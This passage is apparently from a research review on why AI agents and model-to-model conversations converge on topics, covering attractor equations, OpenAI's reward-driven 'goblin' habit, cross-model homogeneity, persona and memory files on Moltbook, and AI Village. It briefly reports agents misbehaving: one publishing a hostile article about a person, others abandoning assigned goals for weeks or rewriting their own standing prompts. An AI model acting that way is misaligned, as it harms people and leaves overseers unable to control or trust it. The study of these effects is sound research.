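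If texts in the chains follow this equation for 50 steps, the slope s equals a⁵⁰, so a stronger attractor in Perez and colleagues' sense implies a *smaller* a and, for the same b, less amplification. Their finding about open-ended instructions therefore does not by itself support Alexander's argument, though such instructions may also increase b by giving the model more room to add things. Perez and colleagues also estimated attractors from only the first ten steps, and by visual inspection these estimates matched the texts after 50 steps, which supports the argument better.

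In other respects the equation is too simple. In *Claude Finds God*, a July 2025 interview, Bowman and Fish broadly accepted that Claude's warmth builds on itself. But the interviewer Clara Collier objected that a self-reinforcing process should become increasingly frantic, whereas Claude's conversations calm down and end in near silence. Fish agreed that simple extrapolation fails, because the conversations pass through distinct stages. When a is positive, a single quantity that starts at zero can only rise towards its endpoint. To produce stages, the equation would need several themes that influence one another, such as talk of consciousness leading to gratitude, and gratitude to farewells. With enough of these links, it could fit almost any transcript, which would make it hard to disprove.

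Not every tendency grows. Ko and Geiping had models answer a questionnaire about their opinion after every turn. When the models had no assigned sides, each settled at its own level, and opinions did not become steadily more extreme. The equation is consistent with this if a is small for opinions, but then researchers would have to measure a separately for each tendency.

### Rival explanations

Mirroring alone cannot explain why a conversation about a criminal network and one with no set topic both ended in spiritual language. Something has to push them in the same direction. In the equation, perfect mirroring means a = 1 and b = 0, so a theme stays as strong as it was at the start. Strong mirroring is still plausible, because some models have high echoing rates.

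Another possibility is that the models have run out of things to do. Bowman describes conversations between Claude models that reach a natural stopping point, turn to gratitude and then enter the blissful state. Mythos Preview's difficulty in finishing and GPT-5.2's exchange about climbing grades both fit this account. However, 13% of safety tests reached the same state even though the model had a task in them. This is a problem for the account unless the model had already finished the task, which the transcripts could show. An experimenter could also test this account by introducing a new question whenever a conversation reaches a stopping point. If the account is right, this should prevent the spiritual stage, not just delay it.

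The third account attributes the pattern to a warm, curious personality that Claude acquired in training. This would explain where b comes from and why other models settle into different patterns. Comparing generations of Claude cannot confirm this account because, as Bowman points out, their training differs in too many ways. A better-controlled test would compare one model before and after its assistant training, with the same partner and opening message.

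These accounts can all be partly true. Training could create a bias, mirroring could preserve it from turn to turn, and the lack of a task could leave nothing to draw the conversation back. To separate them, researchers could measure a and b directly. They would show a model many messages in which the theme has different strengths, collect one reply to each, and fit a line through the results. The accounts predict different things about b:

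| Account | Prediction for b |
|---|---|
| Slight bias that recursion amplifies | Small but above zero from the first reply, and b / (1 − a) matches the endpoint of long conversations |
| Mirroring alone | Zero |
| No task left | Near zero during a task, higher after it is finished |
| Warm personality from training | Much smaller in the same model before assistant training |

The same measurements should also predict what happens when two different models talk. Suppose model A has a = 0.5 and b = 0.5 and reaches 1.0 when it talks to itself, while model B has a = 0.9 and b = 0 and reaches zero. Together they settle at 0.91 for A and 0.82 for B. B moves most of the way to A's usual endpoint, while A hardly moves. Ko and Geiping found this kind of asymmetry with Claude Haiku. Correctly predicting such pairings from single replies would be strong evidence for amplification. If long conversations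 went much further than predicted, the growing context would probably have an effect that single replies do not show.

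## Why do separate agents settle on the same subjects?

In the equation for a drifting conversation, b is the amount of a theme that a model adds by itself. Agents that run on the same model have the same b, so they can arrive at the same subject without reading one another's posts. The best-documented example is a tendency to mention goblins.

### The goblin habit

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in tone. OpenAI searched ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics and found that "goblin" had become 175% more frequent and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company later traced the model's use of these words in metaphors to the model's training.

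With GPT-5.4 the creatures became even more common, especially in answers to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Its standing prompt included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as other responses.

The cause was partly *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model produces many answers and a reward score determines which kinds become more likely. OpenAI compared answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

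OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt. But as training went on, mentions also rose without the prompt, and by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred, and describes a loop that could strengthen it:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain creature words.
3. The model uses these words more often in the answers it produces during training.
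4. Developers reuse some of those answers in *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example texts.
5. The model becomes still more likely to use the words.

The training examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and unusually many raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This supports the fourth step, but OpenAI does not report training a model without these examples, so it is unclear how much they added to the effect of the reward.

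OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI therefore instructed Codex, its coding tool, not to mention them unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove it.

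This loop runs through training and does not require agents to talk to each other. Two agents running on GPT-5.5 could both mention goblins in their first posts on a forum, and someone who saw only the forum might think that one had copied the other. Mentioning goblins is lexical repetition, since a goblin metaphor can appear in an answer about any subject. But training could spread a preference for a subject in the same way.

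### Do different models give similar answers?

Not all agents on a platform run on the same model, so shared weights cannot explain all their similarities. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether different models also give similar answers. They collected 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as one for a motto for a social media page, and sampled 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models. They present detailed results for 25 of these models.

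When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average cosine similarity of its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to different requests scored 0.1 to 0.2, but that baseline is too low. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the models and found that answers to the same request had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas differed. For example, a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief have similar embeddings because both are short texts about time.

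Schaeffer and colleagues still find some excess similarity. Between 20% and 32% of their pairs with different ideas had similarity scores above 0.8, compared with 61.2% of pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. But both responses in each of Jiang and colleagues' pairs came from the same model, so the difference is better evidence that individual models repeat themselves than that different models produce similar responses.

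Labelling the ideas directly gives clearer evidence of agreement. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label the comparisons. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Two answers picked at random would both mention a river about 65% of the time (0.805²), although the models had not seen each other's answers. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may just be reproducing a human preference.

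In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 390 requests in 13 languages. About three people had also written answers to each request. Average similarity was 0.657 between different people, 0.750 between different models and 0.857 between repeated answers from one model. Different models were more alike than different people in every language except Basque. However, the models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, which may have affected the similarity scores. Davey and colleagues showed that length does not explain why one model repeats itself, but they did not repeat that check for the comparison between models.

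What the models share seems to be the general content of an answer more than its wording. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures and put the results on a common scale:

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

N is calculated from the distances between random answers, between different models' answers to the same request, and between one model's repeated answers to the same request. It is 1 if different models' answers are as alike as one model's repeated answers, and 0 if they are no more alike than random answers. For embeddings, the distances were 0.895, 0.176 and 0.101, so N was 0.905. N was 0.341 for word overlap and only 0.115 for the way answers open.

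The value for embeddings looks too high because random answers mostly respond to different requests, the weakness that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. In raw terms, answers from different models were still 74% further apart than answers from the same model. Qiu and colleagues use N only to rank the measures.

Their distinction also helps to interpret changes over time. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, models from different companies became more alike, with the average embedding distance falling from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the requests Jiang and colleagues used, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Among the 15 models that Qiu and colleagues followed from 2024 to 2026, embedding distance also fell, by 10%, but a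 measure that matches individual sentences showed a 9.6% increase in the difference between answers. Newer models may therefore agree more on broad themes and less on particular points.

The reasons for this agreement are still unclear. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared sources of data or training on text from other models, and Patel and colleagues could not rule out either. Later training may also contribute. Qiu and colleagues tracked two series of models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through successive stages of training. The distance between their answers fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after *preference optimisation*, which trains a model towards the answers that a judge prefers.

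None of these experiments tests how agents on a forum choose their subjects. A request for a metaphor about time already sets the subject, so similar answers show only that models treat a given subject in similar ways. An agent deciding what to post also has to choose the subject, and two models that would both compare time to a river could still differ on whether to write about time.

### Three things that agents may share

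One possible reason separate agents settle on the same subject is that they run on the same or similarly trained weights. If an agent has a 30% chance of choosing machine consciousness when it can write about anything, a hundred copies each writing one post will produce about thirty on that subject without any contact. Similar training could give agents on different models a weaker version of the same preference.

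*Shared software and onboarding text* can also point agents towards the same subject. Agents on Moltbook regularly refetch the site's instructions, and *Form Without Function* (2026) quotes two of the lines they receive, "communities need participation to thrive" and "be the friend who shows up". Moltbook can therefore change what many agents read by editing one file, whichever models the agents use. If some agents kept an old copy after an edit, researchers could compare them with the others as a natural experiment.

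Agents may settle on the same subject because they read the same feed. If a story about a security flaw is at the top of everyone's feed, a hundred agents may write about it without responding to each other's posts. If the feed is the cause, the shared subject should change when the feed changes.

### Changing one thing at a time

An experimenter could separate these causes by running 60 agents, each in a private copy of a forum with a recorded feed, so that no agent can influence another. The first run would use six models, with ten agents per model, and give every agent the same onboarding text and feed. The second run would vary only the onboarding text, using six versions with ten agents each, and the third would do the same with the feed.

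For each run, the experimenter calculates how often posts by two different agents have the same topic. If the model affects which topics agents choose, agents with the same model should share a topic more often than agents with different models. The numbers in this table are made up.

| What differs between the six groups | Chance of the same topic within a group | Chance of the same topic across groups | Difference |
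|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Onboarding text | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Feed | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

With these results, the onboarding text would be the main cause. Agents with different texts would still agree 12% of the time, partly because they share a model and a feed and partly by chance, since some topics are common everywhere.

Changing one factor at a time can miss a cause if another factor is enough to produce the same effect. Suppose the model and the text both lead agents to discuss consciousness, and either is enough on its own. Replacing only one will leave the subject in place, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Further runs that change two factors together would reveal the error.

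The choice of models also affects what the first run can show, because models from different companies differ in too many ways at once, as do successive generations of Claude. The Olmo 3 models allow a more controlled comparison because their developers released versions from successive stages of training, all derived from one base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how varied the answers of 13 of these versions were. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples from two other models removed 62% of the base model's variety, while reinforcement learning alone removed 7%.

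Karouzos and colleagues measured variety but not choice of subject. Running forum agents on these versions would show whether fine-tuning also changes what the agents choose to write about. The version for ordinary chat began as the fine-tuned reasoning version, so their shared training history would complicate a comparison between the two.

### Do agents write about memory because of their training?

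Many Moltbook posts concern the agents' own memory and identity. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) describes agents writing about the "void between sessions", and one post quoted in *Autoreflection* (2026) is titled "Every summary is a funeral." One possible explanation is that the models acquired something in training, such as a preoccupation with their own nature.

But the agents' instructions contain very similar language. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, which the program can load at the start of a session, includes the lines "You wake up fresh each session. These files are your continuity". It also calls the file used on the first run a "birth certificate". Other software has adopted this style. The persona file printed in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), which is modelled on OpenClaw's, begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." An agent that reads such lines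 and then writes about continuity may only be elaborating on its prompt. A sentence such as "you are an AI agent among agents" could have the same effect, because it gives the agent a role and an audience that both suggest the same subject.

A third explanation is that the posts describe a practical problem the agents share, much as people on a hiking forum write about blisters. *Autoreflection* follows an agent called Ronin that wrote about memory and identity while dealing with the limits of its own software. Its context was finite, and different ways of summarising old notes lost different information. One of its posts recommended "better file management" rather than philosophy.

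An experimenter could test whether the prompt causes agents to write about their identity by removing the sentence that says they are agents and keeping the model and feed the same. If they wrote about identity much less, the prompt would be an important cause. If they continued, the prompt could still be the cause, because the remaining instructions and descriptions of memory tools would make it obvious that the reader is an agent, so a neutral version would have to reword these too. The experimenter could also give some agents the prompt "you are a lighthouse keeper among lighthouse keepers". If they wrote about being keepers as often as the others wrote about being agents, the prompt's form would explain much of the pattern. If they went back to writing about being an AI, training would be the more likely source.

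Researchers would also need to vary the prompt's wording and the loss of history independently to tell which one leads agents to post about forgetting. Some agents could receive the line about waking up fresh while the software kept their whole history in context. Others could lose their history without receiving the line. The first group should post more about forgetting if agents are elaborating on the prompt, and the second group should post more if they are describing their situation.

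Copies of Claude may talk about consciousness with each other because their partner is an AI, so these conversations don't establish that the model would favour the subject with any partner. The goblin case also shows that a habit rewarded under one prompt during training can appear without that prompt. Removing a prompt from a finished model therefore shows the prompt's current effect, but a preference that remains may still have begun with a similar prompt during training.

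## How do memory and standing prompts keep a topic alive?

Clearing an agent's context removes the conversation but leaves the files on its disk. If one of those files mentions lighthouses, the software can bring the subject back at the next wake-up, even if no other agent has raised it. The software loads the persona file at every wake-up, and it loads notes if they are recent or if a search finds them.

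### What a persona file contains

OpenClaw's default persona file, SOUL.md, has four sections, titled Core Truths, Boundaries, Vibe and Continuity. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the version that most of the study's agents used. This version encourages the agent to have opinions, limits what it may do with private information, describes a tone and tells the agent to read and update its files, but it doesn't name a subject to write about.

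An owner can write a subject into an agent's persona, but even a persona that names no subject can affect which discussions the agent joins. Wilson and colleagues wrote a persona for an agent called Contrarian that favours threads "with strong consensus or hype". An agent with this persona will keep looking for popular views and objecting to them, even if the subjects change.

A second file, AGENTS.md, lists what the agent reads when a session starts: the persona file, a file about the owner, and the agent's notes from today and yesterday. In its main session the agent also reads a long-term memory file. Suppose Juniper notes on Monday that a lighthouse post did well. Juniper will read that note again on Tuesday, but by Wednesday it is no longer on the list. But AGENTS.md also includes an instruction to review the daily notes every few days and copy anything worth keeping into the long-term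 file. If Juniper copies the lighthouse note, it will read about lighthouses at the start of every main session until Juniper or its owner deletes the note.

### When an agent can edit its own instructions

The default AGENTS.md also includes an instruction for the agent to add lessons it has learned to the file, so a mistaken conclusion from a single afternoon can become part of the standing prompt.

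A simple calculation shows why such a line could last. Suppose that in each cycle Juniper adds a line about lighthouses to its persona file with probability 0.02 if the line is missing, and deletes it with probability 0.001 if it is there. In the long run, the line is present in 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.001) of the cycles, or about 95%. If Juniper wakes every half hour, the line takes about a day on average to appear and about three weeks to be deleted. These probabilities are made up, but it is plausible that adding is more likely than deleting, because an agent with such a line posts about lighthouses, as instructed, and sees nothing in the result to suggest that the line is wrong.

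There is little evidence on how often this happens. Wilson and colleagues did not let any of their agents edit SOUL.md. They took this precaution because of a blog post in which Shambaugh described an agent that had published a hostile article about him. They cite this as a case of personality drift and propose an experiment with self-editing agents as future work.

### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

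Wilson and colleagues ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week to test how much an agent's configuration affects its behaviour. One control agent had the default files and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four agents had different personas, four ran on different models, and four had different rules about autonomy and memory. The software started a session for each agent about every 20 minutes, or roughly 400 sessions per agent over the week. In each session, the agent followed the same checklist. It answered comments on its own posts, read the 25 newest posts, commented on three that interested it, voted, and wrote a post "if inspired".

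| What differed between agents | Average words per post or comment | Submolts used |
|---|---|---|
| Persona (4 agents) | 9 to 261 | 4 to 9 |
| Model (4 agents) | 96 to 216 | 1 to 6 |
| Autonomy and memory rules (4 agents) | 66 to 93 | 4 to 11 |
| Control (1 agent) | 92 | 8 |

Personas had by far the largest effect on length, with a 28-fold difference between the tersest agent and the wordiest. The persona instructions explain part of this difference, since Oracle's file recommends one precise sentence over a paragraph and Explainer's calls for complete answers with examples. But the result shows that a standing prompt can still control an agent's style after hundreds of sessions among other agents' posts.

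Wilson and colleagues' count of submolts is a limited measure of the subjects agents discussed, because an agent can discuss anything in the "general" submolt. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 agents used only that submolt, and may have covered many topics there or very few. In one exchange reproduced in the paper, they discuss what makes a memory the same memory after repeated use. Both had the default persona, which includes lines about files and continuity, so the exchange is consistent with agents elaborating on their prompts. But a single conversation can't show whether they would have discussed memory without those lines.

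A difference in the messages that woke the agents also weakens the comparison between models. The control agent's message referred to its persona, while the message for the four model agents told them only to engage with the platform. The control agent's wider range of submolts could therefore come from its model or from the wording. Wilson and colleagues attribute the wider range to system prompt design rather than the model, but the experiment does not support that conclusion because all five agents had the same persona and rules files.

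It is also hard to tell an effect from chance, because the study had only one agent per setting and no significance tests. An agent called Ghost was told to keep its replies short and to be careful about joining new submolts, but it wrote the longest texts of the four agents with modified rules and used more submolts than any other agent in the study.

### How a search brings notes back

The persona file enters the context whatever the agent is doing, but notes have to compete for limited space. A common way to choose among them comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Park, O'Brien and colleagues ran 25 agents in a simulated town. Their software gave every stored note a score:

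score = recency + importance + relevance

Each note's score has three parts, recency, importance and relevance, and each part ranges from 0 to 1. Recency falls with the time since the software last retrieved the note. Importance is based on a rating by the language model. Relevance measures how close the note's embedding is to that of the current situation. The software puts the highest-scoring notes into the context.

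Retrieving a note makes it recent again, so notes that the agent frequently retrieves have an advantage. Suppose recency falls by 1% an hour, and the software last retrieved Juniper's lighthouse note a day ago and its recipe note a week ago. Their recency values are then 0.79 and 0.18. Both notes are equally relevant to today's feed (0.8), and the model rated the recipe note more important (0.7 compared with 0.5). The lighthouse note still has the higher total score, at 2.09 compared with 1.68.

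Notes on a subject can also multiply. Suppose Juniper has 40 notes, 8 of them about lighthouses, and its feed mentions lighthouses in every cycle. The search retrieves only the lighthouse notes, and Juniper writes another lighthouse post and saves one note about it. After t cycles, the share of notes about lighthouses is:

(8 + t) / (40 + t)

It starts at 20%. After 20 cycles, 28 of the 60 notes are about lighthouses, or 47%.

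This growth makes little difference while the feed is still about lighthouses, because the original eight notes were already enough to fill a search that returns five. The extra notes matter once the feed has moved to other topics and Juniper searches for something vague, such as ideas for a post. If such a search returned five notes at random, the chance that at least one was about lighthouses would rise from 69% before the first cycle to 96% after the twentieth.

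The example also assumes that every feed mentions lighthouses. If only a fifth of them do, and Juniper writes about something new the rest of the time, lighthouses stay at 20% of the notes. Storing notes therefore doesn't amplify a subject unless old notes influence new posts. Suppose that in half of the remaining cycles, Juniper picks an old note at random and writes about its subject. The long-run share s then satisfies:

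s = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × s

The solution is s = 0.33, so a third of the notes end up being about lighthouses, although lighthouses appear in only a fifth of the feeds. The equation has the same form as the one for a drifting conversation, with the memory store in place of the partner's last message.

### What experiments on memory have found

Wilson and colleagues' four agents with modified rules provide a small test on a real forum. Two kept their memory files, and the other two had theirs wiped before each session. The table gives the number of submolts each agent used.

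| | Memory kept | Memory wiped |
|---|---|---|
| High autonomy | 8 | 5 |
| Low autonomy | 4 | 11 |

The paper suggests that wiping memory prevents an agent from becoming attached to familiar submolts. This fits the results for the low-autonomy agents, but with high autonomy the agent without memory used fewer submolts. The wipe may also have been incomplete. As the paper describes it, OpenClaw keeps one continuous session for each agent across wake-ups, so earlier conversation could have stayed in the context after the memory files were wiped.

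Three larger experiments measured how memory affects performance on assigned tasks. They tested only single agents or models, which could not choose their subjects or read other agents' posts. The results are therefore evidence about how stored text influences a model, but not about how a population behaves.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared ways for agents to store and use past experience. Agents running on three models practised household tasks, online shopping and simple science experiments in text simulations, adding to their memories over ten rounds. The researchers then froze the memories and tested the agents on new tasks. The average success rate was 53.5% for agents that stored records of past attempts and 49.0% for agents that stored rules and summaries drawn from those records. The highest rate, 59.9%, came from agents that stored only the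 records, derived advice from them as needed and discarded it after the task.

The paper's title makes memory sound worse than it was. A standard agent design that remembers nothing between tasks averaged 40.6%, less than every design with memory. The evidence is stronger against storing the rules that agents derive. In all four comparisons that changed only whether agents kept these rules, keeping them reduced success, by 3 to 28 percentage points.

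Wang, Panaganti and Zhou also describe how an error could survive deletion. A faulty rule leads an agent to take a wrong action, and the record of that action stays in memory after the rule is deleted. When the agent later looks for lessons in its records, it may derive the same rule again. In most of the six settings they examined, new rules were more often harmful if they came from records made while an agent was using a harmful rule. This is only an association. They counted a rule as harmful if agents did at least 5 percentage points worse on tasks where they retrieved it, so a rule retrieved mainly for difficult tasks would also count as harmful.

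The same process could preserve a topic. If Juniper's owner deletes the line "I write about lighthouses" but leaves a month of lighthouse posts in the log, Juniper may write the line again when it next summarises its activity.

In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant memories affect a model's decisions. They gave eight models a professional task along with memories of the user's private life. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the model has to choose how thoroughly to check a large product catalogue before merging it. Memories of such habits worsened between 38% and 83% of the critical settings, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories.

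These are worst-case rates, because the researchers had revised their 105 scenarios to produce as much of this effect as possible in GPT-5.2. Some of the effect also came from words shared by a memory and a setting, such as "quick". After the researchers paired the memories with other scenarios to remove this overlap, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4.

Even a small proportion of biased memories could produce almost the full effect. If topics work the same way, lighthouses could influence Juniper's posts even if they took up less than 47% of its notes. Dabas and colleagues also found that memory software often dropped the context of a preference, so that a remark about novels became a general preference for speed. Similarly, "The lighthouse post did well in the sailing submolt" might become "Write about lighthouses".

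In Wang, Luo and colleagues' *MemTrapBench* (2026), the memories are relevant to the task but encourage the wrong approach. In one case, the history contains puzzles about making 24 from four numbers, all solved with ordinary arithmetic. The next puzzle, with the numbers 4, 1, 1 and 1, requires a factorial (4! = 24). Gemini 3 Flash found this solution without the history in its context but missed it when the history was included.

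The benchmark has 1,050 such cases. Without memory, Gemini 3 Flash scored 85% and Qwen3-30B 82%. With the best of five ways of supplying the history, each scored about 71%. The researchers designed every case so that the earlier approach would fail, so these losses do not show what memory does in ordinary use. On one subset, the score was 92% with no history, 94% with a harmless history and 31% with the misleading one. Shortening the misleading history to a quarter of its length raised the score only to 36%, so its content mattered much more than its length.

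### Months in the AI Village

The AI Village has run agents for much longer than any of these experiments. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes its first nine months, when 19 models worked on 16 goals, such as raising money for charity. Each agent had its own computer, a memory that lasted from one goal to the next, and access to a shared group chat. The agents ran for two hours each weekday at first and for four or more by the end of the year.

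During a competition to sell merchandise, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept missing buttons it was trying to click and recorded the failures in its memory as software errors. Tekofsky suggests that these entries led it to treat the next missed click as another software error. For two weeks it described itself as trapped in its messages, and it published a plea for help. As in the lighthouse example, each failure added a note that affected how the agent interpreted the next one. But the Village had only one copy of each model, with one memory store, so, as Tekofsky points out, it is impossible to tell whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have done the same.

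The OpenAI models o3 and GPT-5 neglected their assigned goals to work on spreadsheets, sometimes for weeks. The two agents had separate memories, which are unlikely to have produced the same habit by coincidence. A shared disposition from training is a better explanation, although the agents could also have influenced each other through the group chat. Notes in memory about an unfinished spreadsheet may then have helped keep the habit going by giving each agent a reason to return to it.

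Later models did better. GPT-5.2 had not abandoned its goals for spreadsheets by the end of 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro continued through setbacks without expressing distress. Improved training probably explains some of this, but the newer agents also had less time to collect misleading notes. Giving GPT-5.2 a copy of o3's memory would help separate these explanations.

AI Digest's *Give each other therapy* describes a week in which the organisers gave the agents the goal of helping one another overcome their recurring problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary, which may contain errors. Grok 4 pressed Enter more than 20 times without success, and stopped after Claude Opus 4.1 told it to click a button instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro posted the same message eleven times in 17 minutes, about waiting for GPT-5, until Opus 4.1 asked what else it could do. The agents also proposed a rule to try something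 different after an action fails twice with the same result.

Gemini later stayed silent for almost three hours, although it sometimes relapsed and repeatedly announced that it was waiting silently. Grok 4 fell back into its old pattern dozens of times. The reminders stopped ongoing loops but did not reliably prevent new ones, as one would expect if the advice was missing from the context when the next loop began. The agents had written their advice in a shared document, but they corrupted the document by editing it simultaneously and lost it several times during the week.

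### An exchange between two agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tried to create a loop between two OpenClaw agents, Ash and Flux. Someone who owned neither agent told them to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question, starting with a question about how agents coordinate. According to the version on the project's website, the exchange took place on 8 February and lasted about an hour, until the agents switched off the scheduled jobs that kept it going. An earlier version reported that it lasted at least nine days. The shorter figure is better supported, because the website links to the chat logs.

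The two agents kept talking because of an instruction, so the exchange is weak evidence that agents fixate on a subject by themselves. However, while they talked, Ash and Flux designed a coordination protocol and saved it as a *skill*, a file of instructions that an agent can load later. Flux also scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. Files and jobs like these are stored outside the context, so they could bring the agents back to the subject of coordination after the conversation has ended, though Shapira and colleagues do not report that this happened.

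They also describe a case in which better records would have helped. An agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept answering messages it had already answered. The researchers first had it track its replies, then limited it to unread email.

### What removing memory can show

Removing accumulated memory did not restore diversity in the closed groups of agents that Kong and colleagues studied, so something other than memory must have contributed to their narrowing. In a closed group, the other agents' latest messages can keep a subject going without any notes.

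This result doesn't rule out an effect of memory on agents that start a session alone with an empty context. For them, a persona file or a note may be the only link to the previous session's topic. The result also provides little evidence about standing prompts, which can stay in place when an experimenter removes the memory store.

Swapping notes between agents would separate the influence of the notes from that of the persona file. An experimenter could give one copy of Juniper a persona and notes about lighthouses, give another copy a persona and notes about recipes, then exchange only the notes and show both copies the same feed. If each copy switched to the other's subject, the notes would be the main influence. If each kept its old subject, the persona file would matter more. If both moved to a third subject, such as machine consciousness, the likely cause would be something they share,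 such as the model or the feed.

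## Do agents reinforce one another's topics?

Juniper's files can lead it to write about lighthouses again without any other agent's involvement. On a shared forum, other agents may also keep the subject going by replying to Juniper's posts, voting for them or copying them. If so, the forum will contain more lighthouse posts than the same agents would have written separately, and the difference is the effect of social influence.

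### A feed as an urn

A *Pólya urn* is a simple probability model of popularity that builds on itself. Suppose a forum starts with one post about lighthouses and one about recipes. An agent picks a post at random and adds another on the same subject. The next agent picks from three posts, the one after that from four, and so on. The chance that the first three picks are all lighthouses is:

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4

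Lighthouses are then the subject of four of the five posts. Recipes are just as likely to reach four, so half of all such forums become this lopsided after three new posts, even though no agent prefers either subject.

In this version, a topic's chance of being picked equals its share of the posts, which makes the reinforcement *linear*. A topic with 80% of the posts gets 80% of the new ones on average, so nothing pulls the forum back towards an even split. The shares gradually settle because each new post changes them less than the one before. If four of the first five posts are about lighthouses, the final share will typically differ from 80% by about 16 percentage points, compared with about 4 points if 80 of the first 100 are. Before the first pick, every final share is equally likely, so one forum in five will end with more than 90% of its posts on one topic.

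Reinforcement can also be weaker or stronger than linear. If L and R are the numbers of lighthouse and recipe posts, a more general rule is:

P(next post is about lighthouses) = L^γ / (L^γ + R^γ)

The table shows what happens when lighthouses have four posts and recipes have one.

| γ | Chance that the next post is about lighthouses | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | An even split |
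| 1 | 0.80 | A stable share that nobody could have predicted |
| 2 | 0.94 | One topic takes nearly all new posts |

A forum that puts popular posts at the top could push γ above 1, because the leading topic would make up a larger share of the posts agents see than of all posts.

Real agents copy only some of the time. Suppose an agent copies a random post with probability r and otherwise follows its own preference, which is to write about lighthouses with probability p. With linear reinforcement, the share of lighthouse posts eventually returns to p for any r below 1, but it may do so very slowly. If r is 0.9 and chance gives lighthouses a lead of 30 percentage points after 10 posts, about 15 points will remain after 10,000 posts. A topic can therefore look permanently established while it is slowly fading.

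### What repeated populations would show

An experimenter could test for reinforcement like the urn's by starting the same forum twenty times with the same agents. If some forums settled on lighthouses, some on recipes and some on chess, that would point to reinforcement, because the agents must have built on small early differences. If all twenty settled on machine consciousness, a shared disposition would be more likely. The conversations Kong and colleagues studied fit the second pattern better, because separate runs stayed close to one another.

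However, agents could still be reinforcing one another's topics even if the forums agree. Agents that slightly prefer writing about consciousness would produce a slight majority of posts about it if they worked alone, but strong reinforcement could make nearly all posts in every forum about it. To detect this, the experimenter would also need to run the agents separately, or start some forums with a large majority of posts on another topic and see whether that majority lasts.

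Moltbook and Chirper.ai have each run only once, so a topic's popularity on either platform can't alone show whether it would dominate again if the platform were restarted from the beginning.

### Agreeing on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran many populations from the same starting point. In each, 24 copies of one model played a naming game in random pairs. Each player chose one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Agents were shown their own last five games but were not told that they belonged to a group.

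With all four models, each population agreed on a single letter. The letter varied between runs, as in an urn model, but some letters were chosen much more often than others. When the whole alphabet was available, the populations consistently chose A, which single agents already preferred.

Some collective preferences did not appear in a single agent's first choice. When the only options were Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, too close to half to count as a preference. By the third game the figure was 56.3%, because the model reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q and then Q against a partner's M chose M next with probability 0.85, but with the letters exchanged it chose Q with probability only 0.45. Similarly, agents might not favour consciousness as a topic in their first post, yet come to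 favour it once they have a history of exchanges.

Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always played the losing letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn an established choice ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. A few scripted accounts might therefore be enough to establish a topic among some models but not others. But agents in this game earned points for matching their partners, so it does not show that agents copy one another without a reward.

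### Following the majority

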